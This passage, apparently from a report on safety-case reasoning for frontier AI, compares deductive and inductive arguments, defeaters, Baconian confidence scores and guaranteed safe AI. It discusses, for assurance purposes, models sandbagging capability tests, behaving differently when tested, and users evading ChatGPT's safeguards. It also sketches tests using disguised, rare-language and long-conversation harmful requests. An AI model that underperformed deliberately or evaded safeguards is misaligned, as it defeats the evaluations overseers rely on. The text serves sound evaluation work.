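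The method also separates what was measured from what the developer wants to conclude. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force found more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of planes returning from combat than in their engines. This did not show that the fuselage most needed armour, because the count covered only planes that had survived, and those hit in the engines had mostly not come back. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended armouring the engines. Similarly, a developer who finds that the model failed 38 of the 40 exercises needs a separate justification for concluding that it cannot help an attacker.

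### Why strong support is not enough

No reviewer can take in a large safety case as a whole, so she has to check it in pieces. Deductive steps make this possible, because the whole argument is valid if every step is valid and every claim keeps its meaning. For each step, she checks whether the subclaims entail the claim above, and whether each claim has the same meaning where the developer establishes it as where the developer uses it. In the cyber template, for example, the tests might support a claim in which "uplift" means a gain in skill, while in the step that relies on this claim it means any increase in the harm an attacker can do. She can find that mismatch by comparing the two passages.

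A reviewer cannot check a step with an admitted gap in the same way as a deductive step. Rushby argues that the developer must believe either that the gap is insignificant, in which case the developer could have called the step deductive, or that another part of the safety case addresses it, in which case the reviewer has to find that part.

Rushby also argues that nobody can estimate the size of the gap. An inductive step has the form

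p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ suggest c

Unless the step is simply a fallacy, some further premise a would complete it:

a and p₁ and p₂ and … and pₙ imply c

If a reasoning step isn't deductive, any doubt about it is doubt about the missing premise that would make it deductive. A responsible developer would state that premise if she knew anything about it. A responsible developer who leaves it out must therefore know nothing about it, so she can't tell how much doubt it should cause.

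However, a developer who doesn't know which hazard her list lacks may still know how often similar lists have lacked one, for instance from the accident records of similar plants. Rushby himself relies on such knowledge when he counts a hazard analysis method's past performance as evidence that its list is complete. His argument is stronger where there is no such record, as with frontier AI, but the lack of a record is then a problem for the deductive reading too, because the developer needs evidence for the premise she adds.

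Some developers support an incomplete step with confidence claims, which strengthen an argument if true but do not make it fail if false. An example is the claim that the testers had years of experience. Rushby sees no way to tell when a step has enough confidence claims. If one really closes part of the gap, he would make it a premise.

Rushby admits that he prefers deduction partly for convenience. DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software three levels less critical. For less critical systems, Rushby would let developers support the same claims with weaker evidence, but not use that evidence to support a weaker claim that merely suggests the next one. He grants that someone might fairly see no difference between the two, but answers that reviewers have a rigorous procedure for checking deductive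 steps and none for checking inductive ones.

### Closing a gap with a sideclaim

Safety cases often argue that the developer has dealt with each hazard on a list, so the system is safe. The step is not valid, because the list may be incomplete. A sideclaim can make it valid:

- General principle: a system is safe if its developer has eliminated or adequately reduced every hazard, alone and in combination.
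- Sideclaim: the list contains every hazard and every dangerous combination of hazards.
- Subclaims: the developer has eliminated or adequately reduced the first item on the list, the second, and so on to the last.
- Conclusion: the system is safe.

Anyone who accepts the first three lines must accept the fourth. Logically, a sideclaim W is another premise, because "if W, then the subclaims imply the conclusion" is equivalent to "W and the subclaims together imply the conclusion". Bloomfield and Rushby keep it separate so that reviewers pay attention to it.

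As with the premises added to the cyber template, the doubt has only moved. The evidence for the sideclaim has to show which method the analysts used to find hazards, how carefully they applied it, and how well it has worked before. Rushby denies that this is a trick. With an inductive step, nobody has to justify how close it comes to being deductive. With a deductive one, the developer tells reviewers "this is where we make our stand", and they know what to attack. (Critics reply that the sideclaim may assert more than anyone could have evidence for.)

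The content of the sideclaim depends on the property. If a system has to respond within 10 milliseconds and its three parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, the sideclaim is that the connections between them add at most 1 millisecond. Safety is harder to divide up, because an aircraft can be unsafe even if its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe.

Some critics doubt that any list of conditions can be complete, even in physics. The law that a metal bar lengthens when heated holds only if no rigid casing surrounds the bar and nobody is hammering one end flat, and the list of such provisos could go on indefinitely. Hempel thought this was a serious problem for the usual picture of scientific theories, though other philosophers disagreed. Rushby treats the provisos the same way as the hazards, by having the developer list the ones the argument relies on and offer evidence that they are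 sufficient.

### Natural Language Deductivism

This way of reading arguments comes from the study of everyday reasoning. The philosopher Leo Groarke defended Natural Language Deductivism, which treats an informal argument as an attempt at a deductively valid one. Unlike the premises of a mathematical proof, the premises of such an argument need only be reasonable or plausible, so its conclusions are only reasonable or plausible too. According to Rushby, Trudy Govier had introduced the name as a criticism because she thought the approach misrepresented informal argument. Bloomfield and Rushby adopt the label "with pride". Govier's objection does little to weaken their position, since they are setting a standard for one kind of document and don't need to describe how people normally argue.

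Assurance 2.0 uses very simple logic. Its software treats each claim as a single unit and checks that the claims connect properly and that every branch ends in evidence or in something the developer has marked as an assumption or a residual doubt. It does not check whether the subclaims entail the claim above them. People judge that by reading the claims and a written justification for the step. So a reviewer who calls such an argument valid is relying partly on her own understanding of ordinary English, and an ambiguous word can lead her into an error that could not occur when a program checks a formal proof.

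### Indefeasible justification

Bloomfield and Rushby also require a safety case to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the verdict. The idea comes from a debate about the definition of knowledge. Philosophers since Plato had often defined it as justified true belief, and in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. Bertrand Russell had already described a similar case. Alice looks at a clock that reads two, and it is two o'clock, but she does not know that the clock stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, but she seems to have been lucky rather than to have known the time.

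Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed in 1969 that knowledge is undefeated justified true belief. The claim that the clock has stopped is a defeater for Alice's belief, because accepting it would make her belief unjustified. In their best-known example, as Rushby retells it, a witness sees Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother says that Tom is away and that his identical twin was in the library. Her statement would undermine the witness's belief, but she has dementia and there is no twin. Because this further fact defeats her statement, the definition of knowledge has to rule out only undefeated defeaters.

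Rushby drops truth from the test because only an omniscient being could confirm that a belief is true. He asks instead whether the justification is good enough. Ideally, that means no new information would make reviewers retract their belief in the case. More realistically, it means they cannot imagine any that would.

He distinguishes two ways evidence can fail. Testing is always incomplete, and developers can manage that by testing more or adding another kind of evidence. Other defects make the evidence worthless, for example if the engineers tested the wrong version or could not reliably tell a pass from a failure. Indefeasibility requires the developer to rule out defects of this second kind, but not to remove every doubt. Assurance 2.0 allows a doubt to remain if the developer has examined it and shown that the risk of having misjudged it, given the worst possible consequences, is below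 a threshold.

### Whether frontier AI can meet the standard

Rushby thinks that assurance requires a space of possibilities that engineers can know and enumerate, and he lists software produced by machine learning among the threats to this condition. Bloomfield and Rushby leave AI systems to other papers, but they likewise ask for "near-complete understanding" of how the system works, which nobody has of a frontier model.

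New information can also arrive very quickly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users found ways round its safety measures within a day of its release. That discovery would have defeated a safety case that depended on those measures.

The more realistic version of the criterion, that reviewers cannot think of a defeater, is weakest for a new technology. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50 per cent chance, before reviewers start searching, that a safety case has a serious overlooked defeater. In a mature field such as aviation, where engineers can draw on decades of accident investigations, reviewers might find such a defeater nine times out of ten. If they find nothing, the chance that one remains is about 9 per cent. In a new field, they might find it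 only three times out of ten, so finding nothing would still leave a chance of about 41 per cent.

Aviation has another advantage. Rushby explains the certification of aircraft software with a model by Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo:

P(no failure in n flights) = p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ

Here p is the probability that the software has no faults, and f is the probability that faulty software fails on a given flight. If p is 0.9, the result never falls below 0.9, even over the hundreds of millions of flights that one type of aircraft may make. That is a good reason to argue for a standard as strict as freedom from faults. But a developer could hardly claim 90 per cent confidence that a large AI model has no faults. If p is zero and the model fails once in a million uses, the chance of a billion uses without a failure is almost zero.

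The allowance for residual doubts does not help much either. If the worst consequence of a mistake is an attack that kills thousands, few doubts are small enough to set aside. For systems of this kind, Rushby suggests gathering and assessing some of the evidence while the system is running. This seems sensible, but it makes the verdict at release provisional.

Some lower claims in an AI safety case could still meet the standard. One might be the claim that the system accepts requests only from registered accounts, since engineers can list the routes by which a request could arrive. But a careful reviewer today can easily imagine information that would change her mind about the top-level claim.

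### Assurance 2.0 applied to the cyber template

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to the cyber inability template in 2025. They chose Assurance 2.0 because its published description was recent and detailed, and because Bloomfield and Rushby expected it to avoid faults researchers had found in other ways of calculating confidence. It was not established practice; in an interview study Barrett and colleagues cite, at most two of 19 practitioners mentioned it as a way of gaining confidence in a safety case.

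Their version of Natural Language Deductivism requires every deductive step to be valid and every inductive step to pass a set threshold of probability or credibility. If all the inductive steps are evidential, this is the same as Rushby's rule. But the wording would also allow an inductive step between two claims, which Rushby wanted to exclude.

Barrett and colleagues expanded the template's subclaim about novel cyberattacks into an illustrative argument. One of its claims is that the developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Three subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and shutting the model down in an emergency. Even if each stage is fast enough, the total could exceed seven days if staff pause between them. The argument therefore includes a sideclaim that the stages follow one another without delay.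 A reviewer can ask whether that is likely in a company whose managers have to approve the shutdown.

At the bottom of the argument, a successful test of the emergency procedure supports the subclaim about the shutdown. A sideclaim states that the test resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues attach a defeater to this sideclaim, namely evidence that people would not follow the procedure under pressure.

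Another branch of the argument starts from the claim that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, and concludes that no AI-enabled novel attack will do so. This step is valid only if the sideclaim guarantees that AI-enabled attacks will do no more damage in the week after detection than earlier attacks did, which is most of what the safety case was meant to establish. Barrett and colleagues say they do not consider the fragment a strong argument. Still, the deductive form makes the fragment's weakest assumption easier to find than it would be in a paragraph about the reassuring history of cyberattacks.

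### Guaranteed safe AI

In Assurance 2.0 a human reader decides whether one claim entails another. Dalrymple and colleagues wanted mathematical proof to do that work. They argued in 2024 that testing could never justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because attackers may find inputs that the testers missed and the system may behave differently when it detects a test. The approach they call "guaranteed safe AI" has three components:

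- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, showing that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

A guarantee of this kind is much stronger than a list of passed tests because it covers every situation the model includes, though it may not hold in situations the model leaves out or gets wrong.

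Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator learned from data ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top level has no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world. They think this level might suit a system's sensors but not its dealings with society. For human behaviour, they suggest that the model allow a set of possible actions and that the verifier check the specification for each. The guarantee then depends on whether the set is wide enough.

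Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that researchers have to learn by observation, because nobody could deduce them even from a perfect physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the world model. Suppose that the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and that a proof shows the system to be safe for n steps relative to the model. The probability that it is safe in the real world is then at least

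(1 − ε)ⁿ

Over 1,000 steps, an error rate of one in a million per step gives a 99.9 per cent chance of no errors, while a rate of one in a thousand gives only 37 per cent. The proof is the same in both cases. It does not determine the error rate, ε, so somebody has to estimate it by comparing the model with the world.

One objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that an AI system could be very dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that accurate models are possible. But humans may be unable to read or audit the AI system's own model. Their better answer is that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Rushby defends sideclaims in the same way.

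### What the programme has produced

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded a programme, directed by Dalrymple, to put these ideas into practice. ARIA originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents, with quantitative guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. Work began in mid-2024.

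The plan changed in late 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so there was less reason to train specialised ones to write the models and proofs. The programme cancelled that strand. Nora Ammann, who had become director by May 2026, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme moved £18 million from the cancelled strand to general tools for modelling and proof. Timely international agreement on gatekeepers also looked less likely. The programme, which is due to end in late 2027, now focuses first on cybersecurity.

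Its immediate products are therefore tools and verified software, and it has not delivered a guarantee for a frontier model. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure. HACMS, an earlier American military research programme, is a good precedent. It used verified components such as the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, and they withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The change of direction also fits Rushby's 2015 guess that deductive arguments would be easier to construct for software correctness than for the safety of a whole system.

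AI may make proofs much easier to produce. Ammann expects that trust will then concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully. Her programme also plans to monitor systems in operation by checking whether new observations fit the mathematical model of their environment. A mismatch may mean that the proof no longer applies to the system's actual situation. Observations that fit the model are further evidence for it, but somebody still has to judge how strongly they support it.

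## The case for steps that support without guaranteeing

Assurance 2.0 treats a reasoning step that falls short of a guarantee as an exception, which the developer should repair or at least flag. In 2023, a group from NASA, the University of Glasgow and the aircraft company Joby Aviation argued instead that such steps are normal in any argument about the physical world, and that a safety case should present them as supporting their conclusions without guaranteeing them. The group used the example of a broken window.

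### The broken window

*Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance* (McCardel, Holloway and colleagues, 2023) begins by pointing out that nothing is evidence on its own. A rock on the floor may be evidence of what broke the window, or of what scratched the floor. Someone who calls the rock evidence is making an argument and leaving most of it unsaid.

To find the unsaid premises, they imagine a smart and generally well-informed opponent who agrees that the rock is there but denies that a rock broke the window. They then ask what else she would have to believe. She might think that the rock was already lying there before the window broke. If the person making the argument thinks otherwise, he adds that belief as a premise. She might also suspect some other object near the window, so he adds that there was none. He doesn't need to add that rocks can break windows, because she already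 agrees. The argument now runs:

- There is a rock on the floor beyond the broken window.
- The rock was not in that exact position before the window broke.
- No other object near the window would have broken it if someone had thrown it.
- Therefore, likely: a rock broke the window.

Each added belief strengthens the argument, but the conclusion could still be false. Someone might have broken the window with a hammer, put the rock on the floor and taken the hammer away. To make the argument valid, he would have to add that whenever the first three lines are true, a rock broke the window. McCardel and colleagues object that this conditional premise "claims too much". A sensible person would not believe that it holds without exception. It also can't persuade the opponent, because she will doubt it for the same reasons she doubts the conclusion. They recommend claiming only that the conclusion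 is "likely", or "very likely" if the support is especially strong.

A developer could treat the hacking exercises in the same way. Suppose the model failed 38 of 40, and the developer concludes that it cannot bring a non-expert up to apprentice level. An opponent might believe that the testers gave the model poor tools, that real attacks take different skills, or that the model held back on purpose. If the developer can deny all three, she adds the denials as premises and writes "therefore, likely". If she can't honestly deny that the model held back, she should choose a weaker qualifier or a more modest conclusion.

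McCardel and colleagues would not replace "likely" with a number, because there is no exact way to decide which background beliefs belong in the argument, and even with a fixed list, people can rarely calculate how probable the conclusion is. They cite Hansson's warning against the "tuxedo fallacy", the mistake of treating every decision as if it were made at a roulette table, where the odds are known. Engineers are more often like explorers in a jungle, who may not even know what dangers lie ahead. So McCardel and colleagues advise readers to doubt any precise figure for the strength of evidence. That is good advice, but a reviewer still needs to know roughly what "likely" means. One developer may use it for 60 per cent and another for 95, and the difference could determine whether a model is considered safe enough to release.

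### An open gap or a doubtful premise

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) argue for deductive steps in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above, they want the developer either to supply the missing information or to record the gap as a residual risk and justify accepting it. On this view, stating a doubtful premise is better than writing "likely", because a reviewer can challenge a stated premise but learns only that something is missing from the word "likely".

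Rushby and the NASA paper disagree less than they appear to. The paper's aviation examples mostly start from records, such as a pilot's licence or a software audit. Rushby would call inferences from such records evidential steps, and he already allows those to be uncertain. In one example, qualified staff have carried out a standard hazard assessment, with accurate assumptions about the aircraft and its crew, so they have very likely identified and characterised the aircraft's hazards. That conclusion is close to the sideclaim Rushby uses to make a safety argument valid. He could accept the NASA paper's argument for the conclusion and then use the conclusion as a premise in a deductive step.

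McCardel and colleagues are right about premises like the conditional in the window example, which only restates the step and so gives reviewers nothing new to investigate. Anyone can make any argument valid by adding such a premise, so this kind of validity is worth very little. But Rushby is right about premises with content of their own, such as the claim that a hazard list is complete, because reviewers can investigate them.

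One of the NASA paper's own examples shows how hard it is to keep such strong premises out. The example's conclusion is that an aircraft's software very likely satisfies its requirements, and the reason given is that qualified auditors found that it met the objectives of the DO-178C guidelines. One of the added background beliefs is that meeting those objectives "ensures adequate quality of this software". This belief is very nearly a conditional that is too strong, and adding it leaves little uncertainty for "very likely" to express.

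Both forms can give the conclusion the same probability, so the choice between them need not change how doubtful it is. The disagreement is mainly about what reviewers will notice. McCardel and colleagues expect that even a non-specialist will see the risk in an argument marked "very likely". This is plausible, but they support it with illustrations rather than a study of reviewers. In one, a pilot with a valid licence, a medical certificate and the right rating may still be unfit to fly because she has taken antihistamines for a cold. A developer could also combine the two approaches by stating every checkable condition as a premise and using a qualifier for any remaining doubt.

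### Toulmin's qualifier

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin had argued in 1958, in *The Uses of Argument*, that formal logic misrepresents how people reason in everyday life. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, a report from the Software Engineering Institute in Pittsburgh, adapt one of his examples:

- Data: Harry was born in Bermuda.
- Warrant: people born in Bermuda are British citizens.
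- Claim, with its qualifier: so, presumably, Harry is a British citizen.
- Rebuttal: unless his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled there.

The warrant is the rule that allows the step from the data to the claim. People often leave it unsaid, and it may need its own justification. Because the warrant has exceptions, the speaker qualifies the claim with a word such as "presumably" or "probably", and can use a stronger word after ruling out more exceptions.

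For the hacking exercises, the warrant might be that a model that fails them cannot help an attacker much. Toulmin would list poor tools as an exception, after the word "unless". In the NASA format, the developer would add the background belief that the tools were good. Rushby would want a sideclaim that the tools were good and that nothing else could make a capable model fail. All three let a reviewer question the quality of the tools, but only Rushby's requires the developer to claim that no exceptions remain.

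Qualifiers are harder to use in a long argument. If a top-level claim rests on ten subclaims, each "very likely", Toulmin's model has no rule for how to qualify the top-level claim.

### Confidence by removing doubts

Goodenough and colleagues looked for a more systematic way to justify a degree of confidence. They took up an idea that Francis Bacon had proposed in 1620, now called eliminative induction, in which people gain confidence in a claim by finding reasons to doubt it and showing that those reasons are false. They write an argument step in the form

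if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …

where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the letters after "unless" are defeaters. The dots are part of the form, because nobody can ever complete the list.

Defeaters come in three types. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeaters, and Henry Prakken drew attention to undermining ones.

- **Rebutting defeaters** are reasons to think that the claim is false. Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro relied on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, answer with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024. A single faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
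- **Undermining defeaters** are reasons to think that the evidence is wrong. For example, the script that marks the hacking exercises might reject correct answers because of their formatting, so the model solved some exercises that appear in the results as failures.
- **Undercutting defeaters** are reasons why the claim might not follow even if the evidence is right. A model may do badly in a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Its low scores are then accurate but do not show that it lacks the ability. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that DeepMind offered no proof that Gemini had not done this.

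A defeater's type can depend on how the evidence is worded. If the developer describes the evidence as "the model tried its best and failed", sandbagging makes that description false and is therefore an undermining defeater. The types are mainly useful for directing the search for defeaters, since a reviewer who checked only for errors in the results would not think of sandbagging.

Sometimes a defeater turns out to be true. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the possible responses. The developer can fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the contrary evidence is mistaken, or accept that evidence and the lower confidence that results. For example, if a model gives dangerous help only in very long conversations, its developer could limit conversation length and claim safety only within that limit.

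### Baconian probability

Goodenough and colleagues score confidence by counting defeaters. If reviewers have identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, the score is i/n. They call this a Baconian probability, a term from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen.

The score counts eliminated doubts and does not follow the rules of ordinary probability. An ordinary probability of zero means that a claim is impossible, but a score of 0/4 means only that nobody has yet eliminated any of four doubts. Before anyone investigates, a claim and its denial can therefore both score zero, whereas their ordinary probabilities must add up to one. Simplifying 2/4 to 1/2 would also change the meaning, because two doubts remain at 2/4 and only one at 1/2.

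Their main example is a program made of four blocks of code. They consider only errors so gross that a block containing one fails every time it runs. One successful test runs three of the blocks, which rules out such errors in those three and raises the Baconian score from 0/4 to 3/4. For comparison, they calculate the ordinary probability. If each block has a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an error, the program is 99.6 per cent likely to be free of them before the test and 99.9 per cent likely afterwards. They think the Baconian score gives more insight into what the test achieved. It shows how much of the program the test covered, but the ordinary probability is the better guide to whether the program works.

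The score also depends on how the developer divides up the argument. The same program has two possible paths through its blocks, and the test follows one of them. A developer who argues path by path would therefore score 1/2 for the same test, with the same block still untested. Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against comparing scores from different arguments.

*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) explains that Cohen meant something else by the term. Cohen's model was Karl von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on blue cardboard and watched whether the bees came back to it. He also varied the food source's shape and smell, in case the bees were using those to find it.

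In Cohen's method, researchers in a field list the circumstances that have proved similar claims false before, starting with the most damaging. The first test varies the first circumstance, the second test varies the first two together, and so on. A claim's grade is the last test it passes. Repeating a test may expose a mistake in the earlier result, but it cannot raise the grade.

Suppose experience shows that harmful requests get past a model most often when users disguise them, less often when users write them in a rare language, and least often when users spread them over a long conversation. The first test would use disguised requests, the second would put disguised requests into rare languages, and the third would also spread them over long conversations. The claim that a model is safe has better support if the model passes all three tests than if it passes only the first, even with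 five hundred more refusals in that first test.

The grades rank claims but do not show how far apart two claims are. Cohen considered counting passed tests as a general measure of support but rejected it, partly because some circumstances matter much more than others. For instance, whether a bird is mating may affect its plumage more than the temperature does.

Goodenough and colleagues drop the ordering and the requirement that each test include the earlier ones. They also add scores together. In the program example, reviewers have eliminated three of four rebutting defeaters, the only undercutting one and none of the three undermining ones, which gives 4/8. Graydon objects that ranks can't be meaningfully added, and recommends giving the new measure another name and telling regulators and developers that its validity needs careful study. The objection is sound, because 2 out of 3 under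 Cohen's rules means that a claim survived the two most dangerous circumstances together, while in the newer version it could mean that reviewers eliminated any two doubts on the list.

### What a count of doubts leaves out

Some doubts matter more than others. In an invented example, a reviewer is 80 per cent confident in a safety claim and sees six mutually exclusive ways it could be false. She gives one a probability of 15 per cent and the others 1 per cent each. Eliminating the five small doubts gives the developer a score of 5/6 and raises her confidence to 80/95, or about 84 per cent. Eliminating only the large one gives a score of 1/6 but raises her confidence to 80/85, or about 94 per cent.

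Goodenough and colleagues acknowledge that some doubts are more likely than others. Harry, for example, is more likely to have foreign parents than to have renounced his citizenship. They planned to take such differences into account but, according to Graydon, later decided that weights were not essential because developers would not pad their lists with trivial doubts. That is a strong assumption, since a company that wants to release a product has a reason to pad its list.

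How much a doubt matters also depends on the rest of the argument. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a safety case that reuses DeepMind's inability argument and adds controls on the model. Many of the case's defeaters would defeat the inability argument if it stood alone, but they weaken the whole case less because it relies mainly on the controls.

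The count also leaves out doubts that nobody has listed. A developer who thinks of three doubts and eliminates them all scores 3/3, which Goodenough and colleagues call "total (Baconian) confidence". One who thinks of ten and eliminates nine scores only 9/10, though she probably knows more about her system. Researchers have begun to use language models to suggest defeaters, which could help reviewers find doubts they had missed, and *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) addresses how to judge the suggestions. But if the software adds fifty trivial doubts, the score will change a great deal even though the safety case has hardly changed.

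A score also does not measure risk. Eliminating seven of ten doubts does not show that a model is 70 per cent likely to be safe, because the three remaining doubts might each have a probability of one in a million, or one of them might be more likely than not. Goodenough and colleagues suggest putting the probability into the claim, for example "the system is safe with 99.99% probability", and counting the doubts about that claim. But the count still does not show how likely the claim is to be false.

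The method is more useful for listing the work still to do. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, prepared assurance cases with probability networks between 2010 and 2016, then used eliminative induction for its 2018 certification. The company calls the approach "still not quantitative" but says it let people question the structure of the argument as well as the evidence. As with severe testing, a doubt should come off the list only if the investigation would probably have confirmed that doubt had it been true.

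### Defeaters inside Assurance 2.0

In 2024 Assurance 2.0 added defeaters while keeping its deductive approach. Bloomfield and colleagues let a developer or reviewer attach a defeater to any part of a safety case, even if the doubt is no more specific than "I think there is something wrong here". The software then marks the affected claim as unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. If an investigation shows the doubt was mistaken, the safety case stands, and the developer can keep a record of the doubt for later readers. If the doubt was justified, the developer has to change the argument or the system, or justify accepting the problem as a residual risk.

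A developer can also build part of the main argument by elimination, attaching an "exact" defeater, which is the direct denial of a claim, and then refuting it. Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. An electrician refutes the claim that the light is faulty by showing that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all sound. The argument is valid only if nothing else could be wrong with the light. Without that condition, the electrician commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent, as in "if the bulb is broken the light is faulty; the bulb isn't broken; so the light isn't faulty". An eliminative argument therefore needs the same kind of completeness sideclaim as an argument from a list of hazards.

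A finished Assurance 2.0 case has no open defeaters, whereas Goodenough and colleagues would let some remain and give the case a lower score. The difference matters for AI because some doubts may stay open for years. DeepMind listed several defeaters to its own safety case and still expected the case to hold in the near future. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reply that DeepMind neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable, so a reviewer could not accept them. They are right to ask for that explanation, because a safety case with open doubts can still be useful, but its readers need to know how much those doubts matter.

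For Bloomfield and Rushby, this debate over doubts is one of four perspectives on confidence, alongside logical soundness, probability and residual risk.

### Five kinds of reasoning

Lee and colleagues, who reviewed 112 studies, go further and argue that no single kind of reasoning is enough for AI. They distinguish five kinds, and the table lists these with their examples.

| Reasoning | Example | What can go wrong |
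|---|---|---|
| Deductive | A system with no external network access cannot send out sensitive data | The premises stop being true when the system changes |
| Inductive | A new model matches the safety scores of earlier versions that people used safely for over a year | The tests do not represent real use |
| Abductive (inferring a cause) | A system stops crashing after engineers repair a memory leak, so the leak was the cause | Another explanation fits as well |
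| Statistical | A system's estimated risk score is 0.18, below the organisation's limit of 0.25 | The metric is poor, or its assumptions are false |
| Analogical | A diagnostic tool shares its design with one that hospitals have used safely for two years | The two tools differ in some way that matters |

They want every safety case to state which kind of reasoning supports each claim. This would help reviewers, because each kind tends to fail in its own way. A reviewer of the diagnostic tool would look for differences between the two hospital systems, while a reviewer of the risk score would ask how the organisation calculated it.

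Some of the labels are too generous, however. Lee and colleagues classify as deductive the argument that a system poses no unacceptable risks because it follows its developer's safety framework and no system that follows the framework poses such risks. The argument is valid, but its second premise is too strong, like the conditional about the rock. They also classify as deductive the argument that a document-evaluation system is safe because it passed checks on its policy, testing, controls and monitoring. That argument isn't valid unless the checks cover everything that could make the system unsafe.

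A single top-level claim may rest on a proof that the system has no network access, a set of test scores and an analogy with an older model. Even if each of these is labelled correctly, the reviewer still has to work out how much doubt they leave about the claim overall.

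## How uncertainty passes through an argument

A valid step guarantees a true conclusion if all its premises are true, but the conclusion can be improbable even if each premise is probable. Suppose a developer has a complete list of ten hazards and, for each hazard, is 95 per cent confident of having dealt with it. Together the ten claims entail that the system is safe. If the doubts about them are independent, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. A reviewer who accepts each claim because it passes a 90 per cent threshold therefore has about a 40 per cent chance of relying on a false premise, even without making any mistake in logic.

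### Adding up the doubts

The philosopher Ernest Adams worked out how much doubt a valid argument can pass on to its conclusion. His basic result, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces to Patrick Suppes in 1966, is that doubt about the conclusion is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises:

doubt(c) ≤ doubt(p₁) + doubt(p₂) + … + doubt(pₙ)

If the argument is valid, its conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false. The probability of that is never more than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. For the ten hazards, these doubts add up to 50 per cent, so the system is at least 50 per cent likely to be safe, however the doubts are related.

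If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, nobody can tighten this limit without further information. The worst case occurs when no two premises can be false together. If at most one of the ten hazard claims could be false, and each had a 5 per cent chance of being false, the chance of an error somewhere would reach the limit of 50 per cent. If the ten claims were instead all true or all false together, that chance would be 5 per cent.

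Barrett and colleagues ran into this limit when they calculated confidence in one claim from their version of the cyber template, that the developer could detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim rests on seven components: the evidential steps for monitoring, revision and shutdown, a sideclaim for each, and the sideclaim about delays. With illustrative confidences of 60 to 90 per cent, the seven doubts add up to 150 per cent, so the premises guarantee no minimum confidence above zero. Multiplying the confidences, which is correct if the components are independent, gives about 17 per cent.

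They then asked how confident a developer would have to be in each component, if all seven were equal, to reach 95 per cent overall. By the sum of doubts,

1 − 7 × (1 − p) = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9929

and by the product,

p⁷ = 0.95, so p ≈ 0.9927

Both methods give about 99.3 per cent. They nearly agree because two premises are hardly ever false at once when the doubts about them are independent and this small. Barrett and colleagues thought such confidence would be extremely hard to reach, and one of the components is a forecast of whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day. The fragment is also only a small part of a safety case. A case with 100 equal components would need about 99.95 per cent confidence in each.

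Only the product assumes that the claims are independent, although Barrett and colleagues say both methods do. The sum of doubts holds however the claims are related, which is why it is so pessimistic. Both methods give only the probability that all the stated premises are true, and the conclusion may be true even if one is false. For example, if detection takes two days instead of one but the revision takes three instead of five, the model is still offline within the week.

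Adding a premise that is at all uncertain lowers the result by either method, so a more thorough argument can seem weaker. Under the DO-178C guidelines, for example, developers of the more critical aircraft software have to write detailed low-level requirements between the high-level requirements and the code, but developers at Level D do not. Most engineers would trust two small steps more than one large one, but the two steps add premises to the calculation. In 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby let assessors correct for this with a factor of their choice. A less arbitrary correction is to include the doubt about the large step itself, since that step gives a better result only when its own doubt is left out.

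### Spare premises and unstated assumptions

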